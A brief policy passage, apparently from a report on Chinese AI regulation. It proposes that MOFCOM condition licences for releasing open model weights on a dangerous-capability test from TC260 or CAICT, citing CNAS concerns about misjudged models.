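MOFCOM would need a technical test to refuse a licence on safety grounds. CNAS warned that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, officials will misjudge some models, and that a wrongly approved open model spreads worldwide. TC260 or CAICT could supply such a test, and MOFCOM could make the automatic licence depend on the result, much as the CAC uses GB/T 45654 in its filing process. Developers would then have a concrete reason to test for severe risks before publishing their weights.
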